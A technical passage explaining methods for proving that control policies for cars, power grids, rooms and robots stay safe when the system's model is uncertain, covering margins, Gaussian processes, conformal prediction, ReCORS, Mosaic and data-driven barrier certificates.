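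Weather is an intermediate case. Meteorologists have good equations for the atmosphere, but small errors in measuring its present state grow until the forecast is useless, so better equations alone would not let them predict whether a cloud will cover a particular solar plant at noon in three weeks. A vehicle's safety often depends on one patch of road. On snow that halves its braking to 3 m/s², the car in the stopping example needs 76.7 metres to stop instead of 43.3. If it relies on the original figure and decides to hold its speed 45 metres from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at 13.8 m/s, or about 50 km/h, even though the safety proof is correct for the braking it assumed.

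### Four ways to repair the model

People who prefer derived models have several answers to these problems. The most direct is to require owners to supply what they know. The standards for computational loads do this, as do the inverter standards that FERC approved in February 2026. The inverter standards require owners of solar and wind plants to provide electromagnetic transient models, which follow the voltage wave itself and so can reproduce errors like those of 2016. Older plants are exempt if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six US grid operators objected to this exemption because they could not accurately assess their grids without the models and had neither the knowledge nor the access to build them. NERC replied that the owners would have to deliberately stress their plants to build the models, which would be expensive and could endanger the grid. It suggested using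 generic models with parameters from similar plants instead, and FERC agreed.

A model supplied by the owner may still be wrong. NERC distinguishes verification, which compares the model's structure and settings with the equipment's documentation, from validation, which compares its results with measurements. (Verification in this sense is much less than a proof of safety.) The August drafts require data-centre owners to document verification, while Meier lists validation among the subjects for later standards. A model could pass verification and still omit an undocumented dip counter. The drafts also will not cover all data-centre load. By Brinckman's figures, that load will reach 79,502 megawatts in the US by the end of 2027, and the 50-megawatt threshold will cover 86 per cent of it. The remaining 11,000 megawatts or so is nearly three times the load that dropped out in July, although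 it is unlikely to be all in one place. Compulsory disclosure is enough when the unknown part is a piece of equipment, its owner has an accurate model and keeps it up to date, and recordings of real disturbances confirm the model. It does not help when the unknown part is the weather or other drivers.

If the equations are right but some numbers in them are unknown, engineers can fit the numbers to measurements. They can estimate a car's braking power from how quickly it slows down, and they can estimate how well a boiler tube transfers heat. This works only if the unknown number affects the measurements. A driver who brakes gently at 2 m/s² slows down equally on dry asphalt and on snow that allows at most 3 m/s², so engineers can learn little about an emergency stop from months of gentle braking. For the same reason, they cannot learn from ordinary operating data at what voltage an inverter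 disconnects.

Fitting also cannot add a mechanism that the equations leave out. NERC's alert gives the example of a relay that disconnects a site after 30 seconds below 85 per cent of normal voltage. No choice of those two numbers makes the relay count voltage dips. With a suitable threshold and a short enough delay, the model would reproduce the loss of load in one recorded event, but it would wrongly predict the same loss after a single dip. Fitting is enough when the form of the equations is well established and the measurements cover conditions close to the dangerous ones. Otherwise engineers need a more flexible predictor, such as a learned model, although that also depends on what is in the data.

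A safety margin is simpler still. If the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s², the policy can always allow 76.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Engineers widely use such margins, which work if they can put an upper limit on the error and know which direction is dangerous. To allow for ice, where braking might fall to 1 m/s², the car would need 210 metres. Or it could keep its 43.3 metres and never drive faster than 8.8 m/s, about 32 km/h, even when there is no ice. On a grid the dangerous direction may itself be unclear, because both high and low voltages can disconnect equipment, and a larger margin against one leaves a smaller margin against the other. Past events are also a poor guide to how large the margin should be. In early 2026, a planner who doubled the largest sudden loss of data-centre load recorded in PJM would have allowed for about 3,000 megawatts, and the July event exceeded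 that.

The most rigorous remedy is to prove safety for a whole range of models, such as every value of braking power from 3 to 6 m/s², or every environment within stated limits. In the stopping example this gives the same answer as a margin, since weaker brakes are always worse. It is more useful when several unknowns interact and nobody can tell in advance which combination is worst. It can also make up for withheld information. A grid planner who doesn't know the settings of Virginia's data centres could assume that any amount of their load may disappear, from nothing up to the combined maximum of the two areas affected in July. By Dominion's figures, that maximum is about 6,400 megawatts if both areas peak at the same time. If the grid survives every loss in this range, the planner can leave the settings out of that part of the assessment. The drawback is that operators must be ready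 for a loss two-thirds larger than any that has occurred.

Such proofs can mislead if the unknown value changes during the run. Suppose engineers prove that the car is safe for every constant braking power as long as the policy knows the value. The car measures 6 m/s² and holds its speed until the last point at which it could stop in time, 33.3 metres from the obstacle. After 15 metres of braking it meets ice that allows only 3 m/s², and it hits the obstacle at 10.5 m/s. The proof is correct but covers only roads with constant grip. A proof that allows the braking power to vary between 3 and 6 m/s² at every moment would have required the car to brake earlier.

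Proving a policy safe for a range of possible systems is enough if the range includes the real system, the computation finishes, and the policy that passes is still useful. Equipment ratings, laws of physics and enforced rules can justify a range, but ranges for drivers and road surfaces mostly have to be justified with data. The result is then conditional. For example, the car is safe if the grip never falls below 3 m/s², and statistics are needed to estimate how often it does on real roads.

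### A test for when a derived model is no longer enough

These conditions suggest a practical test on recordings of disturbances that were not used to build or adjust the model. For each recording, engineers give the model the outside events, vary its unknown parameters over ranges they can justify, and check whether the model allows the recorded behaviour. If it clearly does not, the model lacks some mechanism or a range is too narrow, and a proof on this model would not cover the real system. If the model allows the behaviour in every recording, engineers attempt the proof with the same ranges. The derived model is enough if the proof succeeds within the available computing time for a policy that people would use.

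The car passes easily on a closed test track where repeated emergency stops give decelerations of 5.5 to 6.5 m/s², because it needs only 46.4 metres to stop from 20 m/s. On public roads in winter it fails the last part, unless it can detect ice in time to slow down. A Virginia grid model in which data centres stay connected after a normally cleared fault fails on the recording of 22 July 2024. A model that lets their whole load disconnect can pass that step, but the analyst must still show that the grid survives. The test's obvious weakness is that recordings don't include mechanisms that have never operated. Before July 2024, PJM had no record of an event like this one to test a model against.

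## Learning a model from data and verifying the policy on it

Engineers who cannot write down a system's equations can often record its behavior, fit a model to the recordings and verify the policy on the model. The model's predictions are usually slightly wrong, so a proof has to allow for the error.

### The recipe

Most methods of this kind go through five steps:

1. Record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.
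2. Fit a predictor to them.
3. Find a bound on the predictor's error.
4. Enlarge every prediction by that bound, so that the model returns a set of possible next states instead of one.
5. Verify the policy on the enlarged model.

Suppose engineers have no equation for a car's brakes. They record many stops and fit a model which predicts that half a second of full braking lowers the speed by 3 m/s. They also establish that this prediction is off by at most 0.25 m/s, so the enlarged model includes every loss of speed between 2.75 and 3.25 m/s. If the braking is steady within each half-second, the worst case is a deceleration of 5.5 m/s². With a reaction time of half a second, the car then needs 46.4 metres to stop from 20 m/s, about 3 metres more than if it were certain to brake at 6 m/s². A policy that keeps this distance never hits an obstacle in the enlarged model, and the same is true of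 the real car if the error bound is correct.

The attraction of this approach is that it makes proofs possible for systems without usable equations. If f̂ is the learned model and e its error, the system obeys

s(t+1) = f̂(s(t), a(t)) + e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ ε

Methods based on reachable sets, barrier certificates and finite abstractions already allow for an environment that may behave in more than one way, so they can treat the learned model's error as another disturbance.

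Engineers can also use one learned model to verify more than one policy. If the model's error bound holds for every state and action in some region, they only have to repeat the verification when they change the policy. A carmaker could check each software update on the same model without sending out test cars again, as long as the new policy keeps the car within that region.

Before they rely on the model, engineers can also compute its prediction for any state and action and check that it is consistent with physics. If the model predicts shorter stopping distances on snow than on dry asphalt, something is wrong with the data or the fit.

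A model can combine known physics with parts learned from data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to learn a model, all of which can start from known equations. In the car, the position follows from the speed by physics, so only the braking has to be learned from data.

Bounding the model's error is the difficult step. Samari and colleagues argue that the mismatch between a fitted model and the real system remains hard to quantify, and that this restricts the approach mainly to linear systems and a few special classes of nonlinear ones. (In a linear system, doubling the state and the action doubles the next state.) A low error on the recorded data doesn't establish a bound, because the model was fitted to those data. To obtain one, researchers have either assumed a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between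 recorded states or measured the model's errors on new runs.

### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression relies on a limit of the first kind. It predicts the outcome in a new state from the outcomes in recorded states, and similar states count for more. It also computes how uncertain each prediction is. A function k, which engineers choose, measures the similarity of two states. In the simplest case it equals 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction μ and its uncertainty σ are

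μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(s)

Here y lists the recorded outcomes, k(s) lists the similarities between s and each recorded state, K is the table of similarities among the recorded states, v is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. With a single noiseless recording, the formulas reduce to μ = ky and σ² = 1 − k². In the recorded state, the prediction equals the recorded outcome and the uncertainty σ is zero. In a state whose similarity to it is 0.6, the prediction is 60 per cent of the recorded outcome and σ is 0.8. Far from any data, the prediction returns to its default of zero and σ reaches its maximum of 1, so engineers can use σ to see where they need more data.

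The uncertainty σ is not yet an error bound, because it rests on a statistical picture that the real system need not fit. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, used an earlier theorem to convert it into one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all states in the region at once:

|μ(s) − f(s)| ≤ √β σ(s), where β = 2B² + 300γ ln³(2/δ)

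B limits how strongly the unknown function f can vary, and γ measures how much information the recordings could contain about f. For δ = 5 per cent, the second term of β is about 15,000γ, so the bound is more than 120√γ times the uncertainty σ. The bound is useful only where the data are dense and precise enough to make σ tiny.

Engineers cannot determine B from the data alone. If they assume too small a value, the bound may be false, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error. For systems with sudden jumps, such as an inverter that disconnects at a threshold voltage, no finite B exists with the usual similarity functions.

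### Markov models with interval probabilities

Jackson and colleagues combined this bound with a finite abstraction, in what they believed was the first abstraction-based verification method that did not need known equations. They divided the safe set into square cells and added one state, which the model can never leave, for everything outside the set. They then calculated how likely the system is to move from each cell to each other cell under each action. If these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, the states and probabilities form a Markov model. Because the real system is unknown, they could only give each probability as an interval.

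The probability interval for a move from cell A to cell B depends on two versions of B, one shrunk by ε on every side and one enlarged by ε on every side. If the predictor sends every state of A into the shrunken B, the real system lands in B with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. If the predictor sends no state of A into the enlarged B, the probability is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For two variables and δ = 1 per cent, these intervals run from 0.98 to 1 and from 0 to 0.02. In all other cases the interval runs from 0 to 1, which places no limit on the probability.

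The computer then works backwards from the end of the run. With no steps left, a safe cell has a safety probability of 1 and the unsafe state has 0. With k steps left, the lower bound for cell q is

p_k(q) = min Σ P(q → q′) p_{k−1}(q′)

The sum runs over all cells q′, and the minimum over all actions and all probabilities that the intervals permit. Moderate uncertainty about one step can become very large over a whole run. For example, if the system stays in a certain cell with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 at each step, and otherwise leaves the safe set, its probability of staying safe for ten steps lies between 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

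Because the minimum includes the most harmful action, the bound holds for every policy that chooses among these actions, including policies not yet designed. For a particular policy, engineers can take the minimum over only the actions it uses, which may give a higher bound.

Jackson and colleagues tested the method on systems with two state variables, using 100 recorded points. They used 256 cells for linear systems. For a system that could switch between two sets of linear equations at every step, they found starting cells from which it stays in the safe set for 1,000 steps, whatever the order of the switches. A nonlinear system that slowly spirals outwards was harder, and even with 1,024 cells they could guarantee ten safe steps only from the area around the centre.

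The results depended heavily on ε. In the linear examples, the cells were 0.5 wide and ε was 0.11, which left shrunken cells 0.28 wide. A larger ε would have shrunk them to almost nothing. When Jackson and colleagues made ε smaller, they could no longer be confident that the predictor's error stayed below it, and they lost the guarantee for nearly every cell.

In these examples only the measurements were random, but Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, allow the motion to be random. They learn the whole probability distribution of the next state, again assuming a known bound on the error, and compute a policy along with its guarantee. They tested the method on keeping a temperature between 19 and 22 degrees for 15 steps, using 7,000 recorded transitions for each control action. The probabilities in the table are averages over the starting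 temperatures.

| Cells | Guaranteed safety probability | Safety rate in simulation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 44 seconds |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 2 minutes |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 37 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 4 hours |

The policies were almost always safe, but the method could guarantee only a much lower level of safety. Using finer cells reduced the difference slowly, even for a system with one variable.

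### Compressing the state with an autoencoder

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) avoids the exponential growth in the number of cells by compressing the state before dividing it. The compression uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a long list of numbers into a short one, and the decoder tries to restore the original list. Here the short list has two numbers, so engineers can plot it as a point on a plane.

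Compression creates a problem that the original system does not have, because two different states may land on the same point of the plane and then move to different points. In an example from Reed and colleagues, x becomes x + y and y becomes 0.1x − y at each step. If the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y, the next value of z is 1.1x. When z is 2, its next value is therefore 1.1 if x = 1 and y = 1, but 2.2 if x = 2 and y = 0. A predictor that returned a single value for z = 2 would be wrong for at least one of these states.

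The learned model must therefore return every possible next point. Reed and colleagues give the Gaussian process an extra input that represents the information lost in compression. They compute the range of predictions over all values of this input, then widen it by the error bound. Because they assume noise-free data, they can use a simpler bound of Bσ(s) on the error.

They also transfer the obstacles and the goal to the plane. They sample up to 500,000 states from each region, encode them, draw the smallest convex shape around the points and widen it by a safety margin. This makes each obstacle on the plane somewhat too large. For the goal, they remove every part of the plane that states outside the goal might also be encoded to. They restrict the form of the encoder so that these shapes are reliable, and report at least 99.99 per cent confidence in the transfer.

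In the final check, the computer lists every cell that the widened prediction touches for each cell of the plane. It then looks for cells from which every possible path reaches the goal without meeting an obstacle. If a cell passes, so does every original state that the encoder places in it. Unlike the final check in the 2020 method, this one uses no probabilities.

Reed and colleagues tested the method on three systems:

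| Original variables | Task | Share of the plane verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reach the goal | Practically all |
| 6 | Reach the goal | All |
| 6 | Reach the goal and avoid an obstacle | 47 per cent |
| 26 | Steer a robot past obstacles to the goal with a neural-network controller | 48 per cent |

For the system with three variables, Reed and colleagues divided the original space into cells. They could then prove from the known equations that every starting state reaches the goal, but they could not prove it from a model learned from data. The learned model's error bound made it seem possible for the system to stay in the same cell forever. After compression, they could prove it from the learned model too. For the system with six variables, a coarse division of the original space took 51 minutes and verified only the states that were already in the goal.

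The method is also conservative when it predicts failure. With the obstacle present, it classed some cells as certain failures, but only about 40 per cent of simulated runs from those cells hit the obstacle. The others only passed through the obstacle's enlarged image on the plane.

The robot's 26 variables are its two position coordinates and its distances to the nearest surface in 24 directions. The walls and obstacles do not move, so the two coordinates determine all the distances. Reed and colleagues note that their plane looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. This makes the learned model easy to inspect, but the problem was also much smaller than its 26 variables suggest. Compressing a system with many variables that change independently would lose more information, and the predicted ranges would be wider.

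The distances also jump when the robot passes the edge of an obstacle, which violates the smoothness assumption. To handle this, Reed and colleagues let the model fill in the values between the two sides of a jump. The model then includes motions that cannot occur, and they could not verify the areas near the jumps.

### Conformal prediction

The Gaussian-process bounds depend on B, which engineers have to assume. Conformal prediction needs no such number and works with any predictor, including a large neural network. Engineers set aside some runs that played no part in training, called calibration runs, and measure how wrong the predictor is on each. Suppose they have 199 calibration errors and accept a 5 per cent chance that a new error falls outside the band. The rule is to sort the errors and take number

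(n + 1)(1 − α) = 200 × 0.95 = 190

where n is the number of calibration errors and α the accepted miss rate. If the result is not a whole number, they round it up. The band is then as wide as the 190th smallest error.

This works if the new error comes from the same conditions as the other 199. It is then equally likely to take any place when all 200 are ranked from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is among the 190 smallest is 190/200, or 95 per cent. The result does not depend on the system's equations, its smoothness or the form of its randomness.

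A safety proof needs an error band for every time step, because the predictions must hold over the whole run. The simplest solution is to divide the accepted miss rate among the time steps. For 20 steps and 5 per cent in total, each step gets 0.25 per cent. With 199 calibration runs, the band's width would then be the error ranked 200 × 0.9975 = 199.5, rounded up to 200, but there are only 199 errors. Engineers need at least 399 runs, since 400 × 0.9975 = 399. Even then, the band at each step is as wide as the largest error at that step in any of the runs, so one unusual run can make it too wide to be useful.

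Matthew Cleaveland and three co-authors published a way around this in 2024, which Ma and colleagues adopt. Each calibration run gets a single score for all its steps together:

score = max(w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w_T e_T)

Here e₁ to e_T are the prediction errors at the T steps and w₁ to w_T are weights. With 199 runs and a miss rate of 5 per cent, engineers again take the 190th smallest score, q. A new run has a score of at most q with 95 per cent probability, and in that case its error at every step t is at most q/w_t. The number of steps no longer affects the number of runs needed.

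Errors usually grow over a run, and the weights let the band widen with them. Suppose the errors are typically about 0.1 metres at the first step and 1 metre at the twentieth, and the weights for these steps are 10 and 1. A run with errors of 0.08 and 1.1 metres then has a score of at least 1.1. If q is 1.5, the band extends 0.15 metres on each side at the first step and 1.5 metres at the twentieth. With equal weights, the band would be as wide at the first step as at the last. A computer can choose the weights that make q as small as possible, but it has to use runs separate from the calibration runs, because otherwise the calibration errors would look smaller than those of a new run.

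### ReCORS

The method of Ma and colleagues, called ReCORS, trains a policy and a learned model together so that conformal prediction can certify the result. It begins with random actions, from which a neural network learns to predict the next state. The training gives extra weight to errors in the variables that matter for safety. ReCORS then repeats the following cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record new transitions.
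2. Refine the predictor on these transitions.
3. Adjust the policy to raise the reward and to keep the predicted states, widened by their error bands, out of the unsafe set.
4. Adjust a second neural network, which estimates the width of the error bands, so that the bands are narrow but still cover the target share of outcomes.
5. Extend the safety requirement by one time step when the policy meets the present one, or after a set number of cycles.

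The network in step 4 only guides the training. For the certificate, Ma and colleagues recorded 1,000 new calibration runs under the finished policy. In each run, they started the predictor from the true initial state, let it run on its own predictions and compared these with the real run at every step. The band for step 30 therefore includes the errors that have built up over 30 steps.

They then drew 2,000 new starting states and computed the predicted run from each. A starting state passes if the predicted states, widened by the calibrated bands, stay clear of the unsafe set at every step. If V of N starting states pass, the safety probability is at least

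(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square root corrects for testing only a sample of N starting states, and δ is the chance that this correction is too small. Ma and colleagues set α to 10 per cent and δ to 5 per cent. If all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula gives 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.83, the highest guarantee possible in these experiments.

They tested ReCORS in seven settings:

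| Setting | Variables | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Pole more than 11° from vertical, or cart more than 2.4 m from the centre |
| Car following a lane | 3 | More than 0.7 m from the middle of the lane, or more than 45° off its direction |
| Drone in two dimensions | 12 | Outside the permitted area, tilted by more than 60°, or too close to an obstacle |
| Drone in three dimensions | 20 | The same, with a tilt limit of 72° |
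| Drone in two dimensions with moving obstacles | 6, plus the positions of the goal and the nearest obstacle | Less than 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle |
| Car driving to a goal (CarGoal) | 72 | In a hazardous area, or touching a fragile object |
| Two-legged running robot (HalfCheetah) | 17 | Above a speed limit |

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five existing methods of safe reinforcement learning, certifying all the policies with the same procedure. Four of the existing methods (PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO, CRPO and P3O) limit the expected sum of safety costs, and the fifth, RESPO, uses a learned estimate of the probability of a violation. With the cart and pole, none of the five had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while ReCORS kept a high one for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds).

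RESPO and CRPO also achieved safety guarantees for long runs with the drones, but only because their drones had learned to barely move. The ReCORS drones flew towards the goal with similar guarantees. For the running robot, CRPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned higher rewards than ReCORS but had much weaker safety guarantees. In runs much longer than the certified ones, the ReCORS policies rarely broke the safety limits, at most slightly more often than the best rival method.

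In most settings Ma and colleagues tested, the trajectory-level score gave about the same guarantee as dividing the miss rate among the steps, and for the drone in two dimensions it did worse. They explain that the errors of their trained systems stayed similar over time, so the weights made little difference. They also had enough calibration runs to divide the miss rate, which works for up to 100 steps with 1,000 runs and a miss rate of 10 per cent.

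A guarantee of 0.83 over 2.5 seconds is far too weak for a car or a power plant, although better settings could raise it. To certify 0.997, one could set α, δ and the allowance for sampling to 0.001 each. This would take about 3.8 million starting states, but checking each one takes only computing time. Keeping the bands narrow would be harder. With 999 calibration runs, the smallest number that permits a miss rate of 0.001, the bands would have to be wide enough to cover the worst run, and many starting states that now pass might fail.

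The formula also requires the bands to cover 90 per cent of the runs from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees 90 per cent only on average over starting states. If one starting state in ten is unusual, the bands could miss every run from those states and still reach that average. In the worst case, all the misses fall on starting states that passed the check, so the formula must subtract 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9. If every starting state passes, the bound at 95 per cent confidence falls only from 0.873 to 0.870. If only half of them pass, it falls from 0.42 to 0.37.

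Reuse is also more limited than with Gaussian processes. The calibration errors come from runs under one policy, and a different policy would lead the system through different states. Engineers can keep the predictor when they change the policy, but they have to record new calibration runs.

### Mosaic

Some researchers build a learned model without any error bound and use it to decide where to look for danger. In *Mosaic*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2023) did this for systems controlled by neural networks. They simulated each system 20,000 times with random inputs and recorded its states, the controller's actions and the margin by which the system met its safety requirement (negative for a violation).

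Mosaic uses principal component analysis to compress the recorded states to three variables, then divides each variable into ten intervals, which gives up to 1,000 cells. The probability of moving from one cell to another is the share of recorded transitions that did so. Mosaic labels a whole cell dangerous if any recorded state in it violated the requirement. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, a classifier splits it along the boundary between them.

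The program PRISM can then calculate probabilities on this Markov model. Xie and colleagues used it to check whether the chance of reaching a dangerous cell within ten steps was above 80 per cent. During operation, a monitor ran this check every five seconds of simulated time and switched to a conventional controller if the chance was above that threshold. Before operation, they used the results to guide a search for inputs that make the controller fail. On 13 of 16 search problems, this search found failures at least as reliably as three other search methods.

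Xie and colleagues tested nine neural-network controllers on three systems: a car's adaptive cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a chemical reactor. On new simulated runs, the labels matched the true condition of the system more than 99.9 per cent of the time for the engine and the reactor, but only 86 per cent for the cruise control. They suggest that the cruise control has more state variables and would need a more careful choice of cells.

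The effect of the monitor depended on the conventional controller. One of the cruise-control networks kept a safe distance only 51 per cent of the time. The monitor raised this to 98 per cent, although the car then kept to its target speed less often. For the engine, the monitor lowered the share of safe time from 84 to 76 per cent with one network and from 79 to 70 per cent with another, because the conventional controller it switched to was safe only 72 per cent of the time.

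The probabilities in Mosaic's model do not reflect how much data they are based on. A transition that occurred in 3 out of 10 recorded cases gets the same probability as one that occurred in 3,000 out of 10,000, and a transition that never occurred gets zero. A calculation on this model can therefore miss a danger that was absent from the simulations, and a low computed risk does not prove that the real risk is low. These errors do less harm when the model only guides a search for failures, because running the full simulation can confirm each failure found.

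### Assumptions and sizes

All these experiments used simulated systems. The researchers either had the equations and withheld them from the method, or treated the simulator as a black box. This let them compare the guarantees with what happened, but it also made data easy to collect. ReCORS used between 60,000 and 9 million simulator interactions per setting, and random actions like those at the start of its training would be dangerous on a public road.

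| Method | What it assumes | Largest system in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with interval probabilities (Jackson and colleagues) | A known limit on how strongly the behaviour varies; bounded measurement noise; no randomness in the motion | 2 variables |
| Learned distribution of the next state (Gracia and Lahijanian) | A known bound on the error of the learned distribution | 1 variable |
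| Gaussian process after compression (Reed and colleagues) | A known limit on how strongly the behaviour varies; no noise; enough data to learn the compression | 26 variables, compressed to 2 |
| ReCORS (Ma and colleagues) | New runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs; the policy observes the full state | 72 variables |
| Mosaic (Xie and colleagues) | The simulated runs are representative of the system | Cruise control, compressed to 3 variables |

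ReCORS follows one predicted run at a time and checks whether the band around it touches the unsafe set. It could handle 72 variables without compression because it does not divide the state space into cells. However, its guarantee is for starting states drawn at random from a fixed distribution, whereas the cell-based methods give a bound for each starting cell.

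## Certifying safety from data without a model of the system

When engineers verify a policy on a learned model, the weakest part of the argument is usually the bound on the model's error, especially if the system is nonlinear. Other researchers therefore skip the model, record how the system behaves under its policy, and search for a barrier certificate that fits the recordings. Samari and colleagues call such methods direct, and say practitioners often prefer them because they avoid a separate modelling stage.

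The best argument for direct methods is that a safety proof needs much less information than a model contains. A model of a grid has to predict the voltage at every node, whereas a proof based on a barrier certificate depends only on how a single number, computed from the state, changes from one step to the next. Engineers who bound a model's error have to allow for all of its errors, including any that hardly affect this number. The policy can also be a neural network of any size, because direct methods use only its recorded behaviour.

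### Barrier certificates for random systems

A barrier certificate for a system without randomness may never rise. Random disturbances will push almost any function up on some steps, so the condition has to concern the average instead. A probabilistic barrier certificate is a function B that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ η for every starting state s
- B(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s
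- E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s) + c for every state s

Here s′ is the next state under the policy, E is the average over the random disturbances, η is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and c is zero or more. If such a function exists, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

1 − (η + cT)

To see why, suppose every run stops when it enters the unsafe set. B is at most η at the start and gains at most c per step on average, so after T steps its average over all runs is at most η + cT. B is at least 1 in the runs that entered the unsafe set and at least 0 in the others, so the share of runs that entered the unsafe set is at most η + cT.

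With η = 0.05 and c = 0.001, the bound for 50 steps is 1 − (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90. It falls to zero at 950 steps, which is less than 16 minutes if each step lasts a second, although the system may be no more dangerous then than at the start. A certificate with c = 0 would keep its bound of 0.95 forever, but one rarely exists for a system under constant random disturbance, because such a system usually reaches the unsafe set eventually.

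Only the third condition involves the unknown system. Engineers who have the system's equations can calculate the average for any state. Without the equations, they know only what happened after the recorded states, but the condition must hold for every state.

### Three sources of guarantee

Samari and colleagues classify data-driven methods by how they justify extending conclusions from recorded states to unrecorded ones. The methods rely on statistical sampling, a known limit on how fast the system's behaviour varies, or a known structural property of the system.

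The main sampling method is the scenario approach. Engineers draw states at random, observe what follows each one, and let a computer find a certificate that meets the conditions at those states. Suppose the search has v adjustable numbers, such as the coefficients of B. Then

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + v + 1)

samples are enough to say, with confidence 1 − β, that the conditions fail in at most a share ε of all states. With ten adjustable numbers, a share of 1 per cent and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, engineers need 4,964 samples. Reducing that chance to one in ten billion takes only 6,806.

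High confidence takes little extra data, but the 1 per cent of states that the guarantee doesn't cover is a serious problem. Samari and colleagues warn that it may include rare and critical violations. The voltages at which a plant's relays are about to trip may fill far less than 1 per cent of a grid's state space, but the grid may be at those voltages when safety matters most.

A Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a quantity can change as the state changes, can close this gap. Suppose engineers sample a temperature every 0.1 degrees, so that no temperature is more than 0.05 degrees from a sample. If L is 2 per degree, a condition that holds at every sample with a margin of 0.1 also holds between samples. For a system without randomness, this gives certainty instead of a confidence level. However, the method requires a known L, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with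 the number of state variables, as does the number of cells in a finite abstraction.

Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If engineers know that a system is linear, one recorded run may be enough. Suppose a system has one state variable x and one action u. In the first recorded step, x = 1 and u = 0 lead to 0.9. In the second, x = 0.9 and u = 1 lead to 1.31. Adding the two steps shows that x = 1.9 and u = 1 would lead to 2.21, although nobody tried it. Scaling and adding these steps in other ways gives the outcome for every other state and action. In general, the run needs at least as many steps as there are state variables and actions together, and the actions must vary enough that the steps do not repeat the same information.

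Monotonicity is another useful property. In a monotone system, runs keep their order, so a room that starts warmer than another stays at least as warm. Without random disturbances, any run that starts between 17 and 18 degrees therefore stays between the runs that start at those two temperatures. According to Samari and colleagues, monotone systems occur in fields including transport networks and chemical reactions.

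### The scenario approach on a heated room

*Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) combines random sampling with a Lipschitz constant. Its example is a room with a heater under a fixed control rule. The temperature starts between 17 and 18 °C and must stay below 28 °C for three five-minute steps. The paper uses equations for the room only to simulate it.

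1. They drew 1,018,779 temperatures at random between 17 and 30 °C.
2. For each temperature, the method takes 4,445 simulated steps with different random disturbances, which give an estimate of the average next value of B.
3. A computer searched for a quadratic function B that met all the conditions at the sampled temperatures with as much margin as possible.
4. They compared the margin, 0.076, with the 0.03 that the Lipschitz constant required.

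The margin was large enough. In the notation above, the certificate has η = 0.053 and c = 0.0154, so the probability of staying safe for three steps is at least 1 − (0.053 + 0.046) = 0.90. Salamati and colleagues state this bound with 99 per cent confidence. The 90 per cent probability accounts for random disturbances in the room, and the 99 per cent confidence accounts for the random choice of samples. If engineers repeated the procedure many times with new samples, at most one bound in a hundred should be false.

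The procedure uses about 4.5 billion simulated steps, which is a lot of data for a weak guarantee. A violation is practically impossible here, because the simulated room warms by only about 0.2 degrees per step from 18 °C and is at about 18.6 °C after 15 minutes. Those 4.5 billion steps would also make 1.5 billion complete three-step runs. If none of those runs failed, engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about two runs in a billion fail. But this figure would apply to starting temperatures drawn at random, whereas the certificate covers every starting temperature, including the worst.

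The large number of samples comes from the Lipschitz constant, which Salamati and colleagues calculated as 2,160 from assumed limits on the room's behaviour. With a second room and the same constant, their formula would require nearly 100 billion sampled states.

In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) handled three state variables with 6 million sampled states. They could do so because they used much smaller Lipschitz constants, 1.5 and 10, which they estimated by fitting a statistical distribution to the steepest changes in the samples. These estimates may be too low, and the stated confidence does not account for that possibility.

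One of the problems was to keep three connected rooms below 29 °C for 15 minutes. The lower bound on the probability of doing so was 0.80, at 99 per cent confidence. The same kind of certificate gave 0.875 when computed from the system's equations, so most of the gap between 0.80 and certainty came from the certificate, not the missing model. Another problem was to keep a car within its lane for 0.3 seconds. The bound was again 0.80, but at 90 per cent confidence. The car starts at least 5.5 metres from the forbidden strips on either side and, at 5 m/s, travels only 1.5 metres in that time, so it could hardly have reached them.

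They also designed a heating rule from data and certified it for five hours, with a bound of 0.80 at 95 per cent confidence. In a separate test, all 10,000 simulated runs stayed safe. Even 3 million sampled states were not enough to certify a bound of 0.90, and the shortfall was almost as large as with 100,000.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, found a gap in one step of the longer paper's argument, and the single-room paper contains the same step. The longer paper and the single-room paper both use Chebyshev's inequality to limit the error of the averages in step 2. The inequality applies to one state and one function B chosen in advance, but in this method the computer chooses B after the draws, and the averages have to be accurate at all the sampled states at once. In the room example,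 the inequality allows a 0.5 per cent chance of too large an error at each state. From this alone, the error could be too large at about 5,000 of the million temperatures. Wu and colleagues say the step needs additional justification. Without it, the 99 per cent confidence is not fully proved.

### LUCID

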